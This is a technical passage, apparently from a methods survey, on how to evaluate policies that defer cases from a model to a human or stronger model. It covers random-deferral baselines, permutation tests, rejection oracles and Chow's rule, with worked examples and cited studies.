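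Small differences also need an uncertainty interval before they can be called a gain or a tie. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes passing a small model's least confident answers to a larger model that was less accurate overall. With 10% of answers deferred, accuracy was 0.9335, against 0.9269 for the small model alone. That is about 8 more correct answers out of 1,218, and the paper does not claim an improvement because it has no interval for the difference. Another version of the small model did worse with 10% deferred (0.9294) than alone (0.9409).

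## Deferral that ignores the case

In the weak-model example, the policy that deferred everything except D beat the model alone, even though it kept exactly the cases it should have deferred. Comparing the policy with random deferral reveals this mistake. Random deferral defers the same share of cases but picks them at random, so any difference in score comes from which cases the policy picked.

### A straight line between model-only and human-only

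If every case goes to the human with probability p, a case contributes (1 − p)m(x) + p(h(x) − c) on average. Because p is the same for all cases, the average over the whole set is

$$V_{\text{random}}(p) = (1-p)\,V_{\text{model}} + p\,V_{\text{human}},$$

where V_human already includes the deferral cost. In the running example this is 0.65 − 0.01p, a straight line from 0.65 (the model alone) down to 0.64 (the human alone). At a 40% deferral rate it gives 0.646, so the policy that defers B and D, with its 0.72, gains 0.074 from its choice of cases. A policy that defers only E, where the model fails most often, scores 0.62, while random deferral of a fifth of the cases scores 0.648. Here, deferring where the model is weakest is worse than not looking at the cases at all.

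Statisticians use the same comparison for rules that decide which patients to treat. *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules* (2019) calls random treatment of the same proportion a natural baseline, because it uses no information about individuals. Li and Imai (2024), in *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning*, write the gain over that baseline as a covariance. In the notation used here,

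$$V_{\text{policy}} - V_{\text{random}}(p) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(d(x),\; h(x)-m(x)\big).$$

The gain is positive if the policy tends to defer where the human's advantage is larger than usual. The cost c drops out because both rules hand over the same number of cases. A researcher therefore can't inflate the gain over random deferral by picking a convenient c, but the gain also doesn't show when deferring scores worse than using the model alone. At c = 0.50, the policy that defers B and D scores 0.54, below the model's 0.65, and still beats random deferral by 0.074.

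Li and Imai also warn against using this gain to rank rules with very different treatment rates. In the weak-model example, deferring only D scores 0.54, which is 0.052 above random deferral at the same rate. Deferring everything except D scores 0.55, which is higher even though it is 0.052 below random deferral at its own rate, because it defers more cases to the human.

### The expected value is better than one draw

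With recorded results for both parties, nobody needs to run the lottery. Soen and colleagues take the expected accuracy of random deferral directly from the line between the model's accuracy and the expert's. Drawing one random set of cases instead adds noise for no benefit. If gᵢ is the recorded gain from deferring case i, after cost, the standard deviation of a single draw is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{p(1-p)\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i^2}.$$

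For 1,000 cases from the running example at p = 0.4, this comes to about 0.009, assuming the human's and the model's errors are independent within each kind. One draw could easily give 0.63 or 0.66 instead of 0.646.

*Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a different problem, picking one of a language model's 64 attempts at each question. It compares its method with the top of the random selector's 95% range, which is a stricter test than comparing it with the mean. That range covers only the variation from random selection on a fixed set of questions, so the paper also resamples the questions to assess whether a gain would recur on new ones.

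### When the line bends

The formula assumes that deferring one case doesn't change the results on the others, which is false if the human gets tired. Suppose the human's reward falls in proportion to the deferral rate, by 0.10 at full workload. Random deferral at 40% then scores 0.630, but a straight line between the scores measured at 0% and 100% deferral gives 0.606, so comparing a policy with that line overstates its gain by 0.024. Overloaded experts, like those in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, can have a similar effect, because each deferral lengthens the wait for the others.

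The line can bend much further when an agent defers single steps of a longer task. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) pairs a small language model with a large one. The small model acts by default, and the large one takes over any step where the small model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The second party is therefore an AI and not a person, as it is in Bailo's Doom study.

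The researchers first ran the small model alone on 100 episodes and set the threshold so that an average of five steps per episode would exceed it. The random baseline deferred each step with a probability of five divided by the average episode length, or about 0.21. They then ran 400 episodes of ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form with a limit of 50 steps. These are the results for Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one, with bootstrapped standard deviations:

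| Policy | Success rate | Large-model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0.683 ± 0.025 | 0 |
| Random deferral | 0.770 ± 0.026 | 1,487 |
| Deferral by perplexity | 0.808 ± 0.011 | 1,447 |
| Large model alone | 0.783 ± 0.019 | 9,898 |

Perplexity here measures how low a probability the small model assigned to the words of its chosen action. Deferring by perplexity matched the large model with about 15% of the calls, which is the paper's main result. Random deferral reached 0.770, whereas a straight line between the two models' scores would predict about 0.70. About 70% of the improvement over the small model therefore came without choosing which steps to defer. A likely reason is that a small model often gets stuck repeating itself, and a move from another model can free it at almost any point.

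The remaining lead of 0.038 is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so the results for this pair of models don't show whether choosing steps by perplexity works better than choosing them at random. Piatrashyn and colleagues report that deferral based on uncertainty beat random deferral in every combination of models and environments they tried, which is better evidence than the gap in any one combination.

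### Matching the rate, or the cost

Random deferral has to use the policy's actual deferral rate, which may differ from the rate its designers intended. In the weak-model example, the line rises by 0.019 for every ten percentage points of deferral, so comparing a policy that defers 40% of cases with random deferral at 30% would overstate the policy's advantage by 0.019.

Matching the number of deferrals is easy with recorded results but hard with live agents, because each deferral can change how long the task lasts. With Llama3.3-70B as the small model, Piatrashyn and colleagues' random baseline made 1,099 calls to GPT-5.2 and the perplexity rule made 1,426, a difference that favors perplexity. In MiniGrid, a grid-world navigation task, with Qwen3-80B as the small model, the random baseline made more calls (892 against 697), yet the perplexity rule still had the higher success rate (0.950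 against 0.930).

*Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that consult a stronger model, sets the random baseline's probability of consulting to the policy's total consultations divided by the number of points at which it could have consulted. It fixes this probability before running the baseline, which made between 88% and 98% as many consultations as the policy. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) instead adjusts the probability after each run, aiming for a match within 10%. This worked in two of its three environments but not in ALFWorld, where the random policy called the language model 78, 109 and then 154 times, against a target of about 131.

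Equal numbers of calls can also cost different amounts. In the ALFWorld runs with Qwen3-80B and GPT-5.2, deferral by perplexity cost $16.25 in total and random deferral cost $14.15, even though the random baseline made 40 more large-model calls. The small model's uncertainty rose late in failing episodes, when the prompt contained a long history, so each call had more text to process. The extra $2.10 would have paid for roughly a third more random calls, which might have narrowed the gap of 0.038.

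Matching the random baseline to the policy by count tests whether the policy's signal picks good cases, but matching by cost matters more to whoever pays, because it tests whether the policy beats spending the same money at random. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) recommends matching the number of calls to the stronger model first, then its tokens (the units of text it processes) in a second analysis, and repeating the random baseline with several random seeds. For human reviewers, the natural unit to match is time. If kind D takes a person twice as long as the other kinds, the policy that defers B and D uses as much time as random deferral at 50%, not 40%.

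The random baseline should also go through the same steps as the policy. In *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) had language models look up documents only for questions on which they reported low confidence. This is retrieval rather than deferral, but the control works the same way. Their rule beat a random choice of the same number of questions in 17 of 18 settings, by an average of 0.024 on a score from 0 to 1. But they assembled the random control from stored answers to different prompts, without the extra step that asks for a confidence rating. In one setting, their rule looked up documents for all 500 questions, so a random choice would have selected the same ones, yet the rule still scored 0.015 above the control. Some of the 0.024 therefore probably comes from the prompts or from chance.

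### Confidence helps only if it is informative

Bailo's study tests the choice of cases more directly. It scores separate questions with known answers, so the straight line applies. Several small models chose the next command in Doom, and a slower reasoning model, which was right 69% of the time, answered the 30% of questions on which each small model was least confident. Bailo measured how informative a model's confidence is by its AUROC, the chance that the model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

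| Fast model | AUROC | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with 30% deferred | Gain over random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| Laya, typed-decisions | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.67 | +0.05 |
| Kev 9B | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| Strands Decider | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| doomGemma (trained on the game) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.84 | +0.03 |

Kev 9B and Strands Decider were among the most accurate models without training on the game, but deferring by their confidence was no better than deferring at random. Across nine such models, each tested with two orderings of the answer options, the rank correlation between AUROC and gain was 0.87. The policy in the last row beats random deferral but should still not be used, because doomGemma was better than the reasoning model and the policy only did less damage than deferring at random.

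Bailo picked the base version of Laya and the 30% rate after seeing the results, which could have inflated the gain of 0.15. To check, he split the 42 games into random halves 500 times, chose the fast model and the rate on one half, and measured the gain on the other. He chose the base version of Laya in 489 of the 500 splits. The gain over random deferral was 0.13, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.18. The gain over the better of the two models alone was 0.05, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.11. The choice of cases was clearly better than chance, but the results did not establish that using both models was better than using the better one alone.

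The order of the answer options mattered more than this selection did. When Bailo shuffled the options for the fast model, the base Laya's gain at 30% fell from 0.15 to 0.07.

The base Laya's confidence was also a rather coarse signal. It was high in fights, which the model handled well, and low at exits, which it handled badly, but within one type of situation it was barely better than chance (an AUROC of 0.52). A rule that deferred by type of situation alone might have done as well. A researcher can test for this by deferring at random within each type, at the policy's own rate for that type. *ODAR* (2026), which sends questions along an easy, medium or hard path, beat random assignment by 8.3%. However, the random assignment matched ODAR's proportions only over the whole mixture of benchmarks, so some of the gain could come from telling one benchmark from another.

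### Schedules, shuffles and permutation tests

A fixed schedule, such as deferring every fifth case, also ignores the case. Its expected score is the same as random deferral's if the order of the cases has nothing to do with their difficulty. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) compared a learned rule for intervening in an agent's actions with a schedule that intervened about as often (22.6% and 23.1% of the time). The learned rule improved the agent's score by 0.028, with an interval that excluded zero, and the schedule improved it by 0.008, with an interval that included zero. These results do not establish that the learned rule chooses better, because the direct difference was 0.020, with an interval from −0.004 to 0.044, and a replication gave 0.014, again with an interval that included zero. The paper therefore makes no claim for the learned part by itself.

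Another arbitrary rule comes from shuffling the policy's own scores among the cases and applying the same threshold. The deferral rate stays exactly the same, and only the link between score and case disappears. Repeating the shuffle gives a permutation test of whether the policy's choices have anything to do with who does better:

1. Compute the policy's value from the recorded results.
2. Shuffle its decisions among the cases w times and compute the value each time.
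3. Count the shuffles that do at least as well as the policy, and call that number b.
4. Report the p-value (b + 1)/(w + 1).

One is added to both b and w because the original arrangement is itself one of the possible permutations. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) points out that many software packages instead report b/w, which can be zero. With 999 shuffles, the smallest valid p-value is 0.001.

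A small test set also limits how low the p-value can go. With one case of each kind from the running example, there are ten ways to defer two cases, so even the perfect choice (B and D) has a p-value of 0.1. With two of each, there are 210 ways to defer four, and the perfect choice has a p-value of about 0.005. If cases come in related groups, such as several scans from one patient, shuffling them individually can make the result look more certain than it is.

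If researchers tuned the policy on the same data, they should repeat the tuning after every shuffle. *False Floors* (2026), which studies systems that route requests among safety models, shuffled each model's predictions across requests so that they carried no information about any particular request. A router built on the shuffled predictions still reproduced about a quarter of the original router's advantage.

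A full shuffle also can't show whether a complicated signal adds anything to a simple one. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) examines probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to predict its errors. It swaps the internal signals only between cases where the model's visible outputs were similar, so the shuffled signals keep roughly the information the outputs already reveal. No probe met the paper's full criterion for adding information under this restricted shuffle. The matching is approximate, so this is weaker than an exact test, but it helps test whether a deferral policy needs the probe or could use the confidence the model already reports.

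## The rejection oracle and its best threshold

Random deferral uses no information about the case, so a policy can beat it and still choose badly. The best-threshold rejection oracle is a harder test. It knows exactly how well the model would do on each case, and it defers wherever the model's expected reward falls below a threshold t:

$$d_t(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m(x)<t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad V_{\text{oracle}}=\max_t V(d_t).$$

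V is the value per case defined earlier, and the oracle's score is the highest V that any threshold produces.

In the running example, m(x) takes four different values, so there are only five rules to try. The last column replaces the example's human with one whose expected reward is 0.69 on every case, equal to the original human's average.

| Threshold | Deferred | Deferral rate | Value with the example's human | Value if h(x) = 0.69 everywhere |
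|---|---|---|---|---|
| t ≤ 0.30 | none | 0% | 0.65 | 0.650 |
| 0.30 < t ≤ 0.60 | E | 20% | 0.62 | 0.718 |
| 0.60 < t ≤ 0.80 | E, C, D | 60% | 0.64 | 0.734 |
| 0.80 < t ≤ 0.95 | E, C, D, B | 80% | 0.66 | 0.702 |
| t > 0.95 | all | 100% | 0.64 | 0.640 |

With the example's human, the oracle scores 0.66 by deferring everything except A. That is only 0.01 better than the model alone.

### Why it is optimal against a uniform human

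Suppose the human's expected reward is the same number k on every case. The value of any deferral rule is then

$$V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m(x_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(x_i)\,\big[k-c-m(x_i)\big].$$

The rule has no effect on the first sum. In the second, each case contributes separately, so the best rule defers a case when its bracket is positive and keeps it when the bracket is negative. The bracket is positive when m(x) < k − c, so the best rule is a rejection rule with t = k − c. No other rule based on expected rewards can do better. Knowing h(x) wouldn't help, since it is k everywhere.

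For k = 0.69 and c = 0.05, the threshold is 0.64, so the rule defers C, D and E and scores 0.734. Deferring B and D would score 0.626 with this human, compared with 0.72 with the human in the example.

The two value columns also have different shapes. With a uniform human, each further deferral changes the total by k − c − m(x). Because m(x) rises along the sweep, the gains shrink and then become losses, so the value rises to a single peak and then falls. With the example's human, the value falls, rises and falls again. A dip larger than the noise is evidence that the human's reward varies from case to case. A researcher who raised the threshold step by step and stopped at the first fall would wrongly conclude that the model should never defer.

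The oracle tries every threshold because computing one from the human's average reward doesn't work here either. That method again gives a threshold of 0.64, but deferring C, D and E at that threshold scores only 0.64 with the example's human.

### Chow's rule and the theorem of Madras and colleagues

Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, made the same argument about machines that recognise patterns such as printed characters and can reject a pattern for rescanning or manual inspection. Chow also used m for the probability that the machine's best answer is right. His rule, described earlier, rejects a pattern when m is below 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty for rejecting if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. Passing the case to a human who is right with probability k carries an average penalty of 1 − k, plus c for the handover, so λ = 1 − k + c. Chow's condition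 m < 1 − λ then becomes m < k − c, the threshold derived above. If the human is always right, λ = c.

Madras and colleagues proved that the rejection and deferral objectives coincide when the human's loss is constant, and their theorem leads to the same threshold. If that constant loss is α, each deferral adds α + c to the total loss, so the matching rejection penalty is α + c. When loss is one minus reward, α is 1 − k, and the penalty equals Chow's λ.

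A constant human reward is sufficient for a threshold on m(x) to be optimal, but it isn't necessary. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) studied cascades, in which a small model passes some inputs to a larger one. They proved that thresholding the first model's true probability of being right is optimal at every deferral rate if m(x) and m(x) − h(x) rank the cases in the same order. Suppose the human is half as likely as the model to be wrong on each case, so h(x) = 0.5 + 0.5m(x). The human's reward then varies a lot, but the best rule is still a threshold on m(x), at 0.90 when c = 0.05. The running example fails the condition because the model does better on D than on E, yet trails the human by 0.30 on D and leads by 0.10 on E.

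An experiment with image classifiers by Jitkrittum and colleagues fits this. When the larger model was a generalist trained on all the image classes, a rule using both models' confidence did little better than one using only the small model's. The gains appeared as the researchers turned the larger model into a specialist in dogs.

### What the oracle has that a real system lacks

The oracle has two advantages, and the first is exact knowledge of m(x). *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) considers models that predict a number and may pass a case to a human at a fixed cost. The best rule again uses a threshold, this time on the expected squared error for the case. If a budget instead limits the share of cases the human can take, the ideal threshold passes on exactly that share. Li and colleagues call it "never obtainable",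 because nobody knows the expected error on each case or how those errors are distributed.

The oracle's second privilege is that its threshold is chosen after the results are known, which favors it over a policy that had to fix its threshold beforehand.

A threshold below every m(x) never defers, which is the same as using the model alone, and a threshold above every m(x) always defers, which is the same as using the human alone. If the sweep includes both thresholds, the oracle scores at least as well as the better of the model and the human on the same data. A policy that beats the oracle on a set of cases therefore also beats the model alone and the human alone on those cases.

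Real rejection rules can do worse than always deferring. In Li and colleagues' experiments, always deferring had a loss equal to the fixed cost. Their method was the only one compared that had a lower loss on every dataset, and the others sometimes had a higher one.

The guarantee also holds only on the data used to pick the threshold. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) includes a fairer variant called Global Best, which picks one policy for all inputs from a set whose deferral rules are always-human, always-AI and a range of confidence thresholds. It chooses the policy on one dataset, using a simulator's estimate of the benefit, and measures the result on another. The chosen policy could therefore score below the better single source on the second dataset, even though both single sources were among the candidates.

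### How to build it

Since m(x) is never known exactly, researchers have to approximate the oracle:

1. Fix the model's settings, including its prompt, tools and any randomness in its output. A change to any of them can change m(x).
2. Run the model many times on each case and average the rewards. For an agent, save the simulator's state at the point where the policy decides, and restart from there each time.
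3. Sort the cases by estimated m(x). Put a threshold in every gap between neighbouring values, one below the lowest and one above the highest.
4. Score each threshold, using fresh model attempts for the kept cases and the human's rewards minus c for the deferred ones.
5. Report the highest value with its threshold and deferral rate.

The human doesn't need to repeat any case, because human rewards enter only as an average over the deferred group.

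Step 3 matters because a coarse grid can miss the best threshold. Global Best spaces its thresholds 0.2 apart, at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. In the running example, the oracle's best thresholds are above 0.80 and no higher than 0.95, so the grid misses them. The best score on that grid is 0.65, from never deferring. When several cases tie, a rule can also defer a random subset of them, as Chow noted, to reach deferral rates between those the thresholds give. This adds points to the sweep but can't raise its maximum, because the score of a random split lies between the scores from deferring all the tied cases and deferring none of them.

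For a model that always gives the same answer, Li and colleagues describe a simple way to average over similar cases instead. They take the model's losses on a separate validation set and give more weight to cases that resemble x. In terms of reward, the estimate is

$$\hat m(x)=\frac{\sum_{j} w(x,x_j)\,r_j}{\sum_{j} w(x,x_j)},$$

where r_j is the model's realised reward on validation case j and w measures how similar that case is to x. The validation cases must be different from the ones that trained the model, because a model usually does better on its own training data. *Calibrating conditional risk* (2026) treats this kind of estimate as a problem in its own right and applies it to deferral. The result is an estimated oracle, and its quality depends on how well the similarity measure groups cases of equal difficulty.

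Chow's paper suggests a check on the estimates. He showed that if the machine's probabilities are exact, its error rate at every threshold follows from the rejection rates alone, without anyone checking which answers were wrong:

$$E(\lambda)=-\int_{0}^{\lambda} s\,dR(s),$$

where R(s) is the share of cases rejected when the cost of rejection is s. He proposed comparing a predicted trade-off between errors and rejections with the observed one to test the assumptions behind a design. For a deferral study, this means comparing the average estimated m(x) on the kept cases with the model's success rate there in fresh attempts. If the estimates say 0.875 for A and B together and the model succeeds only 80% of the time, the "oracle" doesn't know what it is supposed to know.

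### Why one attempt is not enough

It is tempting to skip the repeated attempts and put the realised reward in place of m(x). With rewards of 0 and 1, any threshold between them then defers exactly the model's errors. If the human's errors are independent of the model's within each kind of case, a case contributes

$$m(x)+\big(1-m(x)\big)\big(h(x)-c\big)$$

on average. This comes to 0.9925 for A, 0.98 for B, 0.78 for C, 0.94 for D and 0.405 for E, a mean of about 0.82.

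The real oracle scores 0.66. Even the full-information rule, which compares m(x) with h(x) − c like the optimal rule derived by Nalisnick and colleagues, scores 0.72. So a policy that made the best possible decision on every case would appear to be 0.10 worse than this "oracle". The extra reward comes from chance outcomes that no policy could predict. On D, the model fails in four attempts out of ten, and which four can't be predicted from x. A rule that uses m(x) has to treat all D cases alike, while a rule that uses the realised reward can pick out the failures.

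Fresh attempts for scoring remove this advantage, but few attempts still make a poor oracle. The following values are the best over all thresholds, for a large set of cases from the running example:

| Attempts used to estimate m(x) | Scored on the same attempts | Scored on fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

With one attempt, deferring whatever failed the first time scores 0.64 on fresh attempts, so never deferring is better. With ten attempts, the estimates are still too noisy to tell A from B often enough for deferral to help. The rule needs about a hundred attempts to recover the 0.66, partly because there is so little to gain in this example. The ten-attempt row is perhaps more dangerous in practice, because 0.67 looks plausible and gives the researcher no reason to suspect that the estimates are poor.

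Several studies use an oracle based on realised outcomes as an upper limit. *A Case for Rejection in Low Resource ML Deployment* (2022) has an oracle that discards the images on which the model's error was largest. One version also picks the most favorable confidence threshold for each image, and the paper states that no part of its curve is achievable in reality. Jitkrittum and colleagues define a "one-hot oracle" based on whether each of the two models got the answer right. They call it impractical because it needs the true label, and use it to study how much there is to gain.

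In Bailo's Doom study, a selector that deferred only the fast model's mistakes reached an accuracy of 0.76 at a 30% deferral rate. Deferring by confidence reached 0.75, which Bailo describes as close to perfect selection. But the interval around 0.75 ran from 0.63 to 0.82, so the true gap could be much larger than 0.01.

Realised outcomes can serve as training data as long as the network trained on them averages over similar cases. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained small networks to predict, from the first model's output, whether the second model would do better, and some of the training labels were single realised outcomes. In one experiment, a network with hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units fit the training outcomes too closely to generalise. An estimate of m(x) that flexible would bring back the one-attempt problem, because it would reproduce single outcomes instead of averaging over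 them.

### Ordinary confidence thresholds

A real rejection rule replaces m(x) with a confidence score, such as the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer. For a best-threshold comparison, only the order of the scores matters. Suppose the model is badly overconfident, and its scores are 0.99 on A, 0.97 on B, 0.90 on C and D, and 0.80 on E. The sweep is still identical to the oracle's, but the best threshold is now between 0.97 and 0.99. If the scores on A and B are swapped, the sweep defers A before B. Deferring everything except B scores 0.62, and the best option is then never to defer, which scores 0.65, the same as model-only, so the oracle's whole lead is lost.

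Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give a way to measure such mistakes. Let A be the cases that a confidence threshold keeps, and A* the same number of cases with the highest true probability of being right. The ranking error is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}=E[m(x)\mid x\in A^{*}]-E[m(x)\mid x\in A].$$

This is how much less accurate the confidence rule is on kept cases than a rejection oracle with the same coverage. Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, improved calibration but not the ranking. Temperature scaling matters when someone sets the threshold in advance at k − c, because the scores then have to match actual accuracy, but it does little for a rule whose threshold is chosen by trying every value.

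Rabanser and Papernot also use a more demanding upper limit, which assumes that a perfect ranking puts every right answer ahead of every wrong one. For a model with overall accuracy a, this limit is 1 up to coverage a. At higher coverage, it is a divided by the coverage. In the running example, the limit at 40% coverage is 100%, whereas the rejection oracle keeps A and B and is right 87.5% of the time. The oracle's ranking error is zero, so better confidence scores couldn't close that gap. They attribute such gaps to outcomes that the input doesn't determine and to weaknesses in the model itself. A study that reports only the distance to their upper limit can make a confidence score look poor when it already ranks the cases as well as possible.

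A single threshold may also not be the best rule when the scores contain errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are estimated with error, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If a model is overconfident about one class and well calibrated on another, the same reported confidence corresponds to different accuracies in the two classes. If m(x) were exact and the human uniform, separate thresholds would not improve on a single one.

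### A benchmark that scores rewards

Most of these oracles count right and wrong answers. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a rejection oracle for rewards. In its benchmark, a "novice" agent and a simulated expert take turns controlling the same body in grid worlds, video games and robot tasks. At each step, a coordination policy chooses which of them acts. Each step given to the expert subtracts a fraction α of the average reward the expert earns per action, so at α = 1, leaving the whole task to the expert earns about zero. Danesh and colleagues score each policy over several values of α so that no one can pick a single value that favors their method.

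The novice has mastered its training tasks but meets unfamiliar ones in the test, and the policy has no access to the expert during training. To choose among candidate policies, the researchers simulate the test with a deliberately weakened novice standing in for the novice and the real novice standing in for the expert. They compare this method with an "oracle validator", which evaluates each candidate with the real expert on the real test tasks. A second oracle uses reinforcement learning to train a policy directly on test performance.

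Like the rejection oracle, the oracle validator uses the test results to choose, but it doesn't know m(x), and its candidates still rely on imperfect signals. Across 23 methods and 19 environments, Danesh and colleagues found a substantial gap between the learned policies and the best possible ones. They attribute the gap to the simple class of policies the methods considered, not to how the methods selected among them. This suggests that using the test results to choose helped fairly little in this benchmark, and that a better signal or a richer rule would have helped more.

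A full rejection oracle would be harder to build for a task with several steps than for separate cases. At each step, m(x) would be the reward the novice could expect if it finished the task alone, which researchers could estimate by restarting the simulator from that step. But the expert can hand control back, so the benefit of deferring now depends on who acts later. Researchers would have to rerun the whole task at every threshold, and the proof of optimality would no longer apply, because it adds up cases that don't affect one another.

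## What the rejection oracle cannot know

Deferring a case changes its expected reward by h(x) − c − m(x). The rejection oracle has the exact value of m(x) but nothing on h(x), so it can rank cases by how badly the model does on them but not by how much the human would help. In the running example, these rankings are very different:

| Kind of case | Model's expected reward, m(x) | Gain from deferring, h(x) − c − m(x) |
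|---|---|---|
| E | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| C | 0.60 | −0.15 |
| D | 0.60 | +0.25 |
| B | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| A | 0.95 | −0.10 |

A learned policy can therefore outscore the oracle with much less information about the model. Suppose a policy predicts the human's reward correctly but estimates the model's reward as 0.65, the model's average, on every case. It defers A, B and D, where h(x) − c is above 0.65, and keeps C and E. Its estimate of m(x) is wrong by 0.30 on A and 0.35 on E, yet it scores 0.70, compared with the oracle's 0.66.

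Errors in the estimates matter only when they change a decision. Jitkrittum and colleagues give a formula for what a wrong decision costs. If d* is the best rule, which here defers B and D, any other rule d falls short of it by

$$V(d^{*})-V(d)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,d(x_i)\neq d^{*}(x_i)}\big|h(x_i)-c-m(x_i)\big|.$$

The crude policy is wrong only on A and loses an average of 0.10/5 = 0.02, while the oracle is wrong on C and E and loses 0.30/5 = 0.06.

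### When one threshold is enough

Half of the oracle's shortfall comes from using a single threshold. Suppose a rule still distinguishes cases only by m(x), but can also use the human's average reward at each level of m(x). At 0.60, the level that C and D share, the human averages 0.70, so deferring gains 0.05 on average. The average gains from the lowest level to the highest are −0.15, +0.05, +0.10 and −0.10. The rule therefore defers the two middle levels (B, C and D) and scores 0.69. No single threshold can do this, because a threshold that defers B also defers every case on which the model does worse than on B, including E.

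One threshold is enough if the average gain changes sign only once, from positive to negative, as m rises. This property is called single crossing. In the example the sign changes twice, which can happen whenever the human also fails on the cases where the model fails.

The ranking condition of Jitkrittum and colleagues, described earlier, is stricter than single crossing and guarantees that one threshold is optimal at every deferral cost. Suppose three kinds of case have m(x) at 0.30, 0.50 and 0.90, and gains of +0.10, +0.30 and −0.10 when c = 0.05. The sign changes once, so one threshold is optimal. If c rises to 0.25, the gains become −0.10, +0.10 and −0.30. The sign now changes twice, so one threshold is no longer enough. The ranking condition excludes examples like this. A researcher who has checked only the signs at one deferral cost should check them again before using a different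 one.

Computing the averages requires no data beyond what the rejection oracle already uses. With 1,000 cases from the example, 400 would be at the 0.60 level, and the standard error of the human's average there would be about 0.023. The gain from deferring C and D together is 0.05, which is only about twice the standard error but enough to suggest that deferring them helps.

### Human accuracy at each AI assessment

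In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) used averages of this kind to design a fact-checking system. They had GPT-4o, without internet access, estimate the probability θ that each statement was true, and calibrated these estimates so that about 70% of the statements rated 0.7 were true. The AI alone is then right with probability max(θ, 1 − θ), which corresponds to m(x).

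Their approach depends on one curve, which gives people's accuracy at each value of θ they are shown. They call the curve a sufficient statistic because, under their assumptions, it captures everything about human behavior that affects the best design. So a designer doesn't need a separate model of people's effort, biases or private knowledge.

The estimate of the curve comes from 1,501 people who each judged 30 statements with θ on display. At θ = 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI's answer was no better than chance. When the AI was confident, people did worse than if they had copied its answer. The two accuracies crossed at θ = 0.33 and θ = 0.69, so the best policy gives people the statements in between and automates the rest. Expressed as the AI's confidence in its answer, these limits are 0.67 and 0.69. A single threshold would select nearly the same statements, so the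 rejection form loses almost nothing here.

A second experiment tested the predictions on new participants. For comparison, the AI alone was right 73.3% of the time.

| Arrangement | Accuracy expected from the first experiment | Accuracy in the second |
|---|---|---|
| People judge everything without θ | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People judge everything with θ | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI takes confident cases, people judge the rest without θ | 74.8% | 74.7% |
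| AI takes confident cases, people judge the rest with θ | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The best policy beat the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points (p < 0.001). Most of that gain came from dividing the statements between the AI and people, since showing people θ on their share added only 0.2 points, which was not significant.

The curve works only if people's accuracy depends on the probability they see and not on the cases behind it. This was only approximately true, as people without θ did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people. But assuming that accuracy stays the same whatever people see would have been a bigger mistake. On the statements the AI rated least likely to be true, people were right 61% of the time when they saw no assessment and 73% of the time when they saw the group's average rating. A study should therefore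 measure h(x) with the same display that the deferral system will use.

The method also lets a researcher replace the AI without rerunning the human experiment. Agarwal and colleagues did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had web search and was right 86.4% of the time. The best policy would still give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but its predicted lead over the AI alone falls from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. The gain per delegated statement is about 0.05 with GPT-4o and 0.03 with Sol. These figures don't account for people's time, and a deferral cost of 0.05 would cancel both gains unless the policy delegated fewer statements.

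### The human's reward case by case

Averages at each level of m(x) still can't separate C from D, so the rule that uses them gives up 0.03. The full-information rule recovers it by comparing both parties on every case. Mozannar and Sontag derived the optimal rule for answers that are either right or wrong:

$$\text{defer } x \quad\text{if}\quad \max_{y} P(Y=y\mid x)\;\le\; P(M=Y\mid x).$$

Y is the true answer and M is the expert's answer. The left side is the chance that the most likely answer is right, and the right side is the chance that the expert is right. Jitkrittum and colleagues extended this to a fixed, imperfect model and a deferral cost. In the notation used here, their rule defers when h(x) − c > m(x), so it selects B and D and scores 0.72. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) similarly defines an oracle that chooses among language models by each model's true expected performance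 on a prompt.

Nalisnick and colleagues proved that a policy can match this score without knowing h(x) exactly, as long as it is fine-grained enough to identify the cases on which the human is better. The more specialised the human's skill, the finer the policy has to be. At the extreme, the policy would capture so much of the human's skill that the human might no longer be needed.

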